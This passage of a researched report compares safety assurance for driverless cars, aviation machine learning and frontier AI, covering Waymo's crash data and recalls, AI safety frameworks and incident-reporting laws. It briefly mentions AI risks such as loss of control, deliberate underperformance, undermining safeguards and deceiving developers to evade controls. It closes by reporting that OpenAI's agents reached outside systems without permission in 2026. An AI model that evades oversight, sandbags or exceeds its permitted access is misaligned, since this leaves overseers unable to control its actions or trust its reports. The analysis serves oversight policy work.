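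SMIRK also relies on an out-of-distribution check, which looks for inputs that differ too much from the training data. This is attractive when the list of hazards is incomplete, because engineers don't have to specify unusual inputs in advance. According to Burton, the usual response to a flagged input is to suppress the model's output. In emergency braking, that could mean the car doesn't brake. This is the right result for a strange gantry, but if the check also flags 2% of real pedestrians because of their clothes or posture, the car will fail to brake for them. The check can also miss a familiar-looking scene that the detector gets wrong.

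Borg and colleagues found the evaluation of object detection so unintuitive that they recommend training the project team in it. One common score divides the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap by the total area they cover. A predicted box that is the right size but half a width too far to one side scores one third. With a typical pass mark of one half, this counts as a miss, although the car might still have braked for the person it detected.

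Error rates per image are just as easy to misread. At ten images a second, a detector that gives a false alarm in 1 image out of 1,000 gives 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring five detections in a row before the car brakes would remove nearly all of them if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't, because consecutive images show almost the same scene. Burton would therefore include a limit on successive errors among the requirements.

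Choosing between trained models also turned out to be a safety decision. Engineers pick a model using a fitness function, a formula that combines several scores. Suppose one model misses 2% of pedestrians and brakes falsely once every 100 hours, while another misses 4% and brakes falsely once every 1,000 hours. The weights in the formula determine which model goes into the car. Borg and colleagues conclude that the whole team must agree on this trade-off, and an assessor would presumably want to know who chose the weights.

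SMIRK doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and its models produce outputs without explanations. The safety case is valuable because outsiders can inspect every step, but it is weak evidence that AMLAS predicts safety on real roads, because SMIRK runs in a simulator and there are no crash statistics to compare with the argument.

### How much evidence survives retraining

When programmers change a few lines of ordinary software, they can often trace which functions use those lines and retest only those functions. They can't limit retesting this way after a change in training data, because adding images of wheelchair users, for example, could alter how the detector responds to prams, bicycles or people sitting on benches.

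The cautious response to retraining is to discard the earlier test record. In the invented emergency-braking example, the fleet had to drive 12 million kilometres without an unintended braking. A developer who retrained monthly would need a thousand test cars, each driving 400 kilometres every day, to repeat that distance for each new version.

Replaying recordings is cheaper, but reusing them can weaken the evidence. If engineers look at which recordings caused failures, retrain the model, and test it on the same recordings, the verification data has influenced the model. Each retrained version also gets another chance to pass by luck. Engineers can reduce both problems by holding back fresh recordings for each release.

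They can also compare the old and new versions directly. A person whom the new detector misses is either someone the old detector also missed or someone it would have detected. So

$$m_{\text{new}} \le m_{\text{old}} + d$$

where $m$ is a miss rate and $d$ is the rate at which the new version misses people whom the old one detects. Engineers can estimate $d$ by running both versions on the same camera images and examining only the cases where they disagree. Suppose an earlier test showed that $m_{\text{old}}$ is at most 1 in 10,000, and the new version misses nobody whom the old one detected in 300,000 crossings. By the zero-event rule, $d$ is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The new miss rate is then at most 1.1 in 10,000, provided both bounds are right.

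This preserves much of the old evidence, but the allowances add up. After ten updates with the same result each time, the limit has doubled to 2 in 10,000, and there have been ten more chances for one of the bounds to be wrong, so the developer needs to run a new full test from time to time. The comparison also works only if the new version would meet the same situations as the old one. For example, a driverless car that takes bends faster after an update will produce different camera images.

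An assessor could use the record of earlier versions to raise her initial confidence in the new one, for instance through conservative Bayesian inference. She would then have to defend the belief that retraining had not made the detector worse, which is the point in question.

### What the car and aviation authorities ask for

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the car standards to AI. According to BSI, the British standards body, it addresses undesired behaviour caused by systematic errors, random hardware errors or "output insufficiencies" in a vehicle's AI elements. An output insufficiency plays much the same role as a functional insufficiency in ISO 21448. DEKRA (2025), which sells assessments against the specification, says it complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, with extra emphasis on data quality and continuous monitoring.

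According to All About Industries, Clause 14 requires manufacturers to collect field data after release, detect anomalies and control the updates they send to cars. This resembles the feedback in UL 4600, and it depends on monitoring that works in practice. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described the assessment of automated cars in use as conceptual and not yet operational.

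In aviation, EASA calls its approach "learning assurance". It reasoned that if behaviour comes from data, assurance has to cover the data and the training as well as the code. EASA described the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on "unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021).

Two of the requirements are that the data be complete, covering every relevant part of the operating conditions, and representative, covering them in realistic proportions. For example, a set of runway images could be complete because it includes fog, snow and night landings, but have far too little fog to be representative. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, from a two-year research project on approving machine learning, offers a grid for choosing methods to check both properties and handle unusual cases.

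Generalisation is the ability to perform on new data as well as on the training data. Statistics offers a real guarantee here. If a model is wrong on a share $\hat e$ of $n$ independent test inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \le \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. The formula applies regardless of how the network works, provided that the test images are random samples of the conditions in service and were not used to choose the model. The guarantee no longer applies once the aircraft flies somewhere with different conditions.

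That is why EASA also wants monitoring. Engineers define an operational domain for the system, and the organisation watches for inputs outside it and for worsening performance. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect drifting data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said a learned traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026 and that its safety would be assessed continuously in service.

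The agency limits what can go wrong in other ways. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as saying that it will initially restrict how critical a learned system may be. Models may not learn during operation in certified settings, so developers must train them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. This gives engineers a fixed version to test, though it doesn't restore the evidence that retraining undermines.

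None of this is a binding aviation rule yet. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A further proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a new draft of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August. The previous issue, from March 2024, states that it isn't definitive guidance, but EASA can use it in individual certification projects until there are formal rules.

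The industry is writing its own standard through a joint committee that SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed in 2019. SAE calls the standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee first published a statement of concerns about how machine learning fits existing certification, and later a taxonomy. The draft standard went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but the working group's page at EUROCAE listed a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

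### Can anyone show that the data cover enough?

EASA and the Swedish team both think a developer can make an acceptable argument for a learned component if its use is narrow enough. The developer restricts the operating conditions, adds protection that doesn't depend on the model, and monitors the component in service. SMIRK shows that a team can complete such an argument. The early candidates for approval in aviation also fit this pattern. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected runway-overrun warnings to come first, followed by traffic detection. A pilot who gets no warning from either can still look out of the window and check the other instruments.

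Critics object that nobody can show the data are sufficient without knowing which features of the input matter to the model. Suppose engineers describe road images by 12 features, such as weather and time of day, with four values each. There are nearly 17 million combinations, so a million images could cover at most 6% of them. The engineers might instead aim to cover every pair of values from different features. There are only 1,056 pairs, so they could reach 100%. But neither percentage accounts for a feature the engineers didn't list. If the model has trouble detecting people in yellow clothing and nobody recorded the colour of clothes, the engineers could cover every pair without finding the problem.

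There is decent evidence that engineers do overlook such features, including Koopman's account of yellow clothing and the lidar study by Adee and colleagues, in which experts could not explain almost half of the unusual scenes. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and others, who consider it an open question how to decide that a safety case covers a particular concern sufficiently. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further. According to Halldale, it considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical work in aviation if people can't understand or trace their inputs and decisions.

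*Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (University of Warwick, 2025) describes a framework that the university and the self-driving company Wayve have proposed for testing datasets against an operational design domain. This should help with conditions named in the domain, but it is hard to see how it could answer the objection about features that nobody named.

The objection is right about coverage but does not apply to all evidence from data. A random sample contains unlisted features in roughly their real proportions. If 1 in 1,000 pedestrians wears a yellow raincoat, 30,000 randomly sampled crossings will include about 30 people in yellow raincoats. A detector that misses a third of them will miss about ten in the test, and the developer will see that something is wrong without having listed raincoats. However, the sample has to come from real use and cover more than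 a few dry weeks.

Random sampling stops helping when the feature is very rare or the permitted failure rate is very low. No developer can sample enough flights to show that a learned system meets aviation's strictest failure limits, so EASA has good reason to restrict such systems to less critical functions at first.

An independent safety layer can reduce the need for such samples if engineers can specify it without learning. They can then assume that the learned component may fail at any time, as aviation engineers assume of any single part, and argue that the layer will keep the aircraft or car safe. This argument works well for a limit on how far a system may turn an aircraft, because an ordinary program can check an angle. Pedestrian detection is harder to protect this way because nobody can write a simple rule that recognises a pedestrian. A radar rule that stops the car for every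 large object would protect the wheelchair user the detector missed, but it would also stop the car for a steel gantry.

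## What driverless fleets have shown

Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, and its cars use machine-learned components to recognise what is around them. The fleet is therefore the largest test so far of whether a company can argue that a system is safe enough to release when its list of hazards is incomplete, and then find the missing hazards before they kill someone.

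### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it deploys new software, new hardware or a service in a new city. All nine authors work for the company. The criteria fall roughly into three groups:

| Main basis for the decision | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Measured or simulated driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision rate; stops and slowdowns that block traffic; compliance with traffic rules |
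| Whether staff have completed the work properly | System safety analysis; verification of requirements; handling of software bugs; risk management; monitoring in service |
| Expert judgement | Cybersecurity; behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists; scenarios that could cause severe injury |

For the collision avoidance tests, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out, and compare the result with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. Each group of scenarios has a minimum score. The predicted collision rate combines real crashes, near misses and simulations of what might have happened, and Waymo compares it with a human rate at each level of severity.

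The paper doesn't give Waymo's pass marks, so an outsider can't tell how close any release came to failing. Favarò and colleagues don't think anyone can currently add the risks from all sources into one number. Instead, the person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior managers, who make a recommendation to a Safety Board. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has sometimes been enough to block or restrict a deployment.

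The board can also cap the fleet's mileage, divide it among cities and introduce a release gradually. These limits help even against hazards nobody has listed, because halving the miles roughly halves the expected harm from those hazards too.

Two criteria deal with unknown hazards more directly. Under the severe-injury criterion, experts judge how confident they are that Waymo can shrink the set of unknown dangerous scenarios. Their evidence may include a discovery curve, which shows how quickly new scenarios are still being found. The in-service monitoring criterion covers the hazards that remain and allows Waymo to suspend part or all of the service.

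In Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company describes crash data from the road as the check on all these predictions.

### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Its own figures come from reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The human figures come from police records, weighted towards the districts where the taxis drive most. Both exclude freeways. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, the comparison comes out as follows:

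| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are derived from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark rate as exact, so they don't cover errors in it.

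Three serious crashes is a very small number. Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" in this category if it can't get the police report in time. If three of those unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would fall to about 90%.

The injury benchmark includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that human drivers are thought not to report. Without the allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%. The result depends more on San Francisco, which has a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix, and accounts for well over half of the injury crashes that Waymo counts as avoided. Without San Francisco, the reduction would still be about 73%. An error in either the allowance or the San Francisco benchmark would change the size of the benefit but probably not its direction.

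The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. Waymo says it can't compare its crash rate with that of careful drivers because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the taxis use only roads mapped in advance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries, which seems a good answer to the point about empty cars.

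The newest peer-reviewed results cover far fewer miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues first compared 7.1 million Waymo miles with human driving and found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes. They later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. Waymo's current figures use the same methods.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did not need the allowance for unreported crashes. They read descriptions of 977 incidents involving several companies and judged, for each real crash on a public road, whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. Smart Cities Dive reports that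 Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, against 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

The study is a preprint, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that its central judgement is subjective. It found large differences between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different outcomes over different periods, so both could be right, but the 90% figure is not a measure of the general benefit of driverless cars there.

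Neither comparison supports a claim about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports up to the end of 2024, but that means little over only 50 million miles. Even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million that the zero-event rule requires at the national death rate Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles, and it includes deaths in its serious-injury figure instead of reporting them separately.

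The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. The pooled record is good evidence that the company's releases have been safe on average, but weaker evidence that the current version is safe.

### Hazards that appeared in service

Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions two of Waymo's earlier recalls. In one, the cars could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. The other followed a 2024 collision with a utility pole and concerned how the cars detected and responded to poles. Towed vehicles and poles are common, so a hazard analysis could easily have included both and still missed the circumstances in which the software would handle them badly.

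On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The software could detect standing water and slow down, but it might not stop on faster roads, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The car had therefore detected the hazard but lacked the right response. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions the same day and began a recall of 3,791 vehicles four days later, but the restrictions weren't enough. In May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were entering flooded streets, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

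**School buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, a Waymo drove around one, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, called it an "edge case" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). School buses stop every day in most American cities, so anything unusual was in the details of the encounter. After several more incidents, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. Even after the recall, Waymo vehicles illegally passed another stopped bus in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

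**Closed freeway lanes.** Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. At the launch, according to Baron, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, so the company knew about the general hazard before the first passenger travelled. By June 2026, its cars had driven into closed freeway areas at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven around San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Some had passed ramp-closure signs.

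The recall filing attributed this partly to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). If that is right, the software's protection against one hazard helped cause another. Engineers who examine hazards one at a time can easily miss an interaction like this.

Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July with new software. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. A new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had no final remedy, so it kept the cars off freeways.

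None of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, but this is weak evidence that such entries are safe. If the incidents were independent and equally likely to cause a collision, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of a collision would be about 24% per entry, and road workers would want a much lower limit.

**Police signals.** The other recall announced that day covered cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo had corrected the software before it filed the notice. It is too early to know whether the correction will prevent further failures.

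The most damaging case was a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further, and that the crash was one reason Cruise's driverless programme shut down.

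Pulling over after a collision is usually right, but it becomes a hazard if the car hasn't detected that somebody is trapped. An analysis concerned mainly with avoiding collisions may not cover this case. Cruise's average crash rate would not have revealed the problem either, because the behaviour matters only after a rare kind of crash.

In most of these cases, the company could have named the general hazard in advance, but it hadn't anticipated the particular circumstances or worked out the right response to them. The repairs failed in a similar way. After the construction-zone recall, the cars presumably handled the closures that engineers had studied, then met others that the new software didn't cover. Reopening the entry in the hazard log is much easier than showing that a repair covers the whole class of situations, especially when the repair involves a learned component.

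### What regulators now require

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Teoh and colleagues explain that the order at first covered almost any physical contact, and that since June 2025 its thresholds have been closer to those for police reports. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. The order also covers only crashes, so a taxi that drives through a closed construction zone without hitting anything could be missing from the data.

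California took the strongest action against the freeway problem when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can safely deal with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states.

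A ban like this puts the burden of proof back on the company, but it doesn't establish how much proof is enough. The people who approved the July repair presumably thought it was adequate too.

The United Nations has made the safety case an international requirement. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, run a safety management system, validate any simulations they rely on, and monitor and report on vehicles in service.

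GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists UN Regulation No. 185 as covering cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles in countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The parallel Global Technical Regulation can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It requires evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*.

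Neither text relies on a single pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, describes the draft as using a structured argument instead of a single "bright-line performance metric". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) explains that earlier UN and European rules used human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. Under the new rules, assessors will have to judge whether an argument is sufficient, much as they do under ISO 21448.

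The drafters know that the rules are unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, they plan to work on remote assistance, which the first version does not cover, and to amend or improve the requirements for safety cases and in-service reporting. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

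### A low crash rate with hazards still missing

Driverless cars have few injury crashes but keep driving into closed lanes and past school buses. The crash rate and the recalls concern largely different situations. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo counts as avoided are collisions between vehicles at junctions, where its cars had 15 and human drivers would have had about 404. A car that always watches the road and never drinks can prevent many of these collisions, but it can still fail at something most people do without thinking, such as understanding a row of cones.

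If such failures are rare, or usually end without injury, they barely affect the average. The eleven times Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in the autumn would have added nothing to its injury count even if the comparison had included freeways. A Los Angeles Times analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. The recalls don't cast doubt on that finding, but the low rate gave no reason to think that the hazard list was nearly complete.

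Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, argued after the IIHS study that people should judge driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles instead of overreacting to a viral video. He is right about how to judge whether the cars reduce injuries overall, but crash data can miss a hazard that a video reveals. On 6 November, a Waymo on a San Francisco freeway tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The car hit nobody, so a count of crashes would have left the incident out. Footage spread widely online, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, and the state cited the incident when it explained the ban five days later.

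More of the early evidence came from outside the company. In May, a passenger told CBS News that his taxi had sped up through a construction zone with police behind it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Passengers and police officers notice such mistakes because they know what a closed road looks like. The car's software may not record an event as unusual if the weakness that caused the mistake also keeps the software from detecting it.

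Waymo could reduce this dependence on witnesses with a safety performance indicator for closed-lane entries, checked against road authorities' closure records. Crossing the indicator's threshold would have to trigger action, because Waymo kept its fleet on the freeways after eight entries in about five weeks, and three more followed on 9 November. Either the company had not recognised what the earlier entries were, or it had and decided to keep driving.

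## How frontier AI developers and regulators handle risks not on their lists

Developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, list a few dangers that could kill many people or do enormous damage, and test for those. They don't try to list everything that could go wrong. Engineers listing a driverless taxi's hazards can start from its one job, carrying passengers by road, but a frontier model has no single job. One customer may use it to write software and another to ask about chemistry. It can also run as an agent, using tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction.

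### From a danger to a safeguard

AI companies list the risks they monitor in frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. Most of these companies monitor two to four domains, usually chosen from cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model.

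For each domain, the developer works out how a model could contribute to a disaster and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. It then evaluates whether a model has reached the threshold and promises particular safeguards if it has. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, a model can reach the top cyber tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

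OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had critical cyber capabilities. When evaluations have left this kind of doubt, OpenAI has treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Aviation engineers similarly treat a chip's unexplained failures as if the condition they are studying had caused them.

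Write $L$ for the list of domains, $c_d$ for a model's measured capability in domain $d$, $\theta_d$ for the threshold and $S_d$ for the safeguards. The framework then amounts to a set of conditional promises:

$$c_d \ge \theta_d \;\Rightarrow\; S_d \qquad \text{for each } d \in L$$

A danger outside $L$ has no test, threshold or safeguards of its own, so a model could become much more dangerous in that way without triggering any of the developer's promises.

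Because the domains are broad, a developer can list a hazard without knowing what will cause it. "Loss of control" covers every way in which people might fail to direct or stop a model, just as "braked without need" covers braking for gantries and for drain covers. The evaluations are narrower, though, because somebody has to design each one around a scenario.

### Three companies and the unlisted risk

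OpenAI has two frameworks in force. One of them, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger must meet all five of the framework's criteria to count, which means it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability is a problem for unlisted risks, because it excludes any danger that nobody has learned to test for, however severe.

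OpenAI puts some risks that don't meet its criteria for tracking into Research Categories, for which it is developing threat models and evaluations. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

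OpenAI promised more in its first framework, a beta version. Stelling and colleagues point out that this version included a workstream for finding and adding new categories of risk, and that OpenAI admitted in it that its list of tracked risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

OpenAI wrote its second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet Californian and European law. Its four categories are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI has therefore put persuasion back on a list, under another name, about a year after removing it, but only partially. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no tiers for it.

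For anything outside the four categories, OpenAI refers to "structured processes" that draw on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. It doesn't describe the steps or name any risk it considered and left out. It promises to reassess the framework at least once a year, taking into account incidents elsewhere in the industry.

Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "systematic risk identification". Its framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The company also considers whether a model might use its reasoning to get around human control. In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. These give the company another level to watch for within domains it already lists, but don't help it find new ones.

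Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3 in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues had found version 2.2 better than most at explaining why it left risks out, but it contained almost nothing on how Anthropic would find unknown ones. Version 3 drops the company's promise to pause development unilaterally and relies on Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic could use either to describe a new danger before setting a threshold for it, but a description commits the company to much less than a threshold does.

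### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% on one it barely acknowledges and 100% on one it treats in an exemplary way. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may"). One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

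Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere bottom with 8%. The median was 18%. The results on unlisted risks were much worse:

| What the framework should contain | Result |
|---|---|
| A process for finding unknown risks | Nine companies score 0%, and the other three at most 10% |
| Reasons for leaving risk domains out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% |
| A way to feed red-team findings into models of risk | No company scores above 10% |
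| A route from a newly found risk to a changed framework | Ten companies score 10% or less |

Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, may turn up new risks. Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three companies describes a deliberate search for new categories of risk.

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, but at most 10% on unknown risks, because nobody has published a good practice for them.

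Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or replicating on their own, on the grounds that research into their likelihood is immature. OpenAI treats uncertainty the opposite way in its rule for thresholds, counting it against a model that it can't show to be below a threshold.

The scores measure what companies promise in one type of document. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because the company might have stopped since then. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether companies search for unknown risks, though they are good evidence that outsiders can't hold them to doing so. A high score wouldn't prove much either, because the method checks whether a commitment exists, not whether it works. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third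 overall, but this doesn't seem to have helped G42's score on unknown risks.

### What the law adds

In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks", the same four that OpenAI lists. They must also look for others. To do this, they list possible risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, taking account of incidents and near misses, and then decide which risks are systemic.

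METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Code. The framework covers the four risk categories, then turns to "identifying any additional systemic" risks. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply with the law, and doesn't believe the sample would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

This duty to search resembles Clause 7 of ISO 21448 and has the same weakness, which is that an assessor has to judge whether the search was good enough. OpenAI's search produced only the four risks it was already obliged to cover. There may be no fifth risk, but a thorough search that found nothing new would look the same on paper as a cursory one.

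The Code also requires reports of serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Each period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year. If something materially undermines the case for accepting a model's risks, they must update their report on that model. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. These conditions are similar to the safety performance indicators in UL 4600, except that OpenAI doesn't promise a measurement for each one.

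California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as breaking it. The law covers "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Unlike the Code, SB 53 doesn't require developers to look for risks beyond these three.

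Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve someone being hurt or a catastrophic risk coming true. The exception is when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline.

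These definitions create a second list, so the authorities may never learn of an event that injures nobody and fits none of the descriptions, even if it is the first sign of a new kind of danger.

### Collecting events that fit no category

Medicine and transport have long had systems for collecting reports of harm that nobody predicted. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford, proposes the same for AI. It argues that many risks depend on where and how people use a model, so tests before release can't reveal them. Developers also know far more about their models than regulators do. In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

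Gailmard and colleagues list six choices that the designers of a reporting system must make. SB 53 can be read as one set of answers:

| Choice | California's answer |
|---|---|
| Which events to report | Critical safety incidents |
| What to report, and how | The date, a short plain description and why the event qualifies |
| Who reports | Developers must; members of the public may |
| How soon | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
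| Who receives the information | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymised summaries from 2027 |
| Penalties and protections | Fines for developers; protection for whistleblowers |

One proposal would make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest voluntary, for fear that a broad duty would bury regulators in poor reports and lead companies to comply as superficially as possible. That fear is reasonable for an agency with a small staff. But the first sign of an unlisted danger is often a near miss, which a company could keep to itself under this proposal. Voluntary reports of near misses will work only if companies expect to benefit from making them, and a company facing a lawsuit may not.

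Gailmard and colleagues describe such systems as passive, since the authority waits for reports to arrive. Somebody must therefore notice the event first.

### Three incidents in 2026

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI's agents reached outside systems without permission on several occasions. For three of these incidents, dates are available for most stages of the feedback loop.

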